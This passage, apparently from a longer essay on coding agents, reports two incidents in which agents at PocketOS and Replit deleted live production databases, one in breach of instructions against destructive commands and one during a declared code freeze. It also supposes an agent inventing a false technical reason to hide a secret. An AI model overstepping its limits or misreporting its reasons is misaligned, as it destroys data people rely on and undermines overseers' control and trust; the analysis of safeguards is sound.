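The best-known accidents with coding agents involve deleted data. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database, which customers rely on, and its backups. The founder, Jer Crane, made the incident public. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent had run into mismatched credentials in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It then used an access token with very broad permissions to send one command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

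The agent apparently didn't realise what the token could reach, or that the same command would remove the backups. A long-serving engineer might have known these facts about how PocketOS had set up its systems. But missing context is only part of the explanation. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent also had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

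Missing context explains an earlier accident even less well. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports, from Lemkin's posts, that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change the live system. The agent had been told about the freeze, the most important piece of context, and acted against it.

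In both cases, narrower permissions would have been a more dependable safeguard than better guesses by the agent. The agent at PocketOS could not have used a staging-only token to delete the live database, whatever it believed. The retailer can apply the same approach to design by requiring both departments to approve any pull request that changes both address modules. The approvers don't have to explain their reasons to the agent.

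Neither accident happened because an agent misjudged a company's politics or plans. Such mistakes don't cause sudden failures that would make the news, so we can learn very little from published incidents about how often agents make them.

### Whether an agent should read private messages

A company could improve its agents' guesses by letting them read its email and chat. However, even an agent fixing a postcode would then have access to messages that employees wrote to each other, including some about illnesses, pay disputes or complaints about a manager.

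The calculation above suggests that the benefit of opening the archive is often smaller than it seems. The most sensitive fact, the sale, didn't affect the best choice, and an engineer could have given the useful fact in a sentence. So a company can first ask which decisions the archive would change and whether a less private source would be enough.

OpenAI's new Model Spec has rules for an agent that already has such access. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to this context, preferably silently or naturally, but should not overgeneralise from it, override the details of a request or reveal private information.

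It can be hard to use a secret without revealing it. Suppose the billing engineer has confirmed that the duplication was an accident, and the developer asks for a merge. An agent that has read about the sale would have good reason to hesitate, but it couldn't explain why without revealing the sale. If it refuses without giving a reason, the developer will wonder what it knows. If it invents a technical reason, it is being dishonest, and the invented reason may end up in the records that later agents read.

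The more often agents refuse for other reasons, the less a refusal reveals. If the retailer's agents refuse to merge modules whenever either a team or a sale requires separation, a refusal raises an observer's estimate of a sale from 11% to 17%, using the earlier probabilities. But if they refuse only because of a sale, an observer who sees a refusal can be certain of the sale. A company that wants to protect a secret this way therefore needs a broad rule that also blocks many harmless merges, which is the same drawback that caution had before.

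Once employees know that an agent reads the chat archive, careful ones will discuss delicate matters by phone, so the archive will contain less of the politics the agent was supposed to learn about. Some departments may refuse to share their messages at all. An agent that could read only the billing director's messages would get a detailed account of one side of the argument and might trust it too much.

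Whoever controls the agent could also ask it what it has read. Golden Triangle's divisions spent years resisting a database that let headquarters inspect their accounts, and an agent with access to everyone's messages would let headquarters inspect much more. A company could reduce this risk by letting the agent search only channels whose members have agreed, and by giving those members access to a record of each search. The agent would then miss the sale, but it might still find the message explaining why billing has its own copy of the address check.
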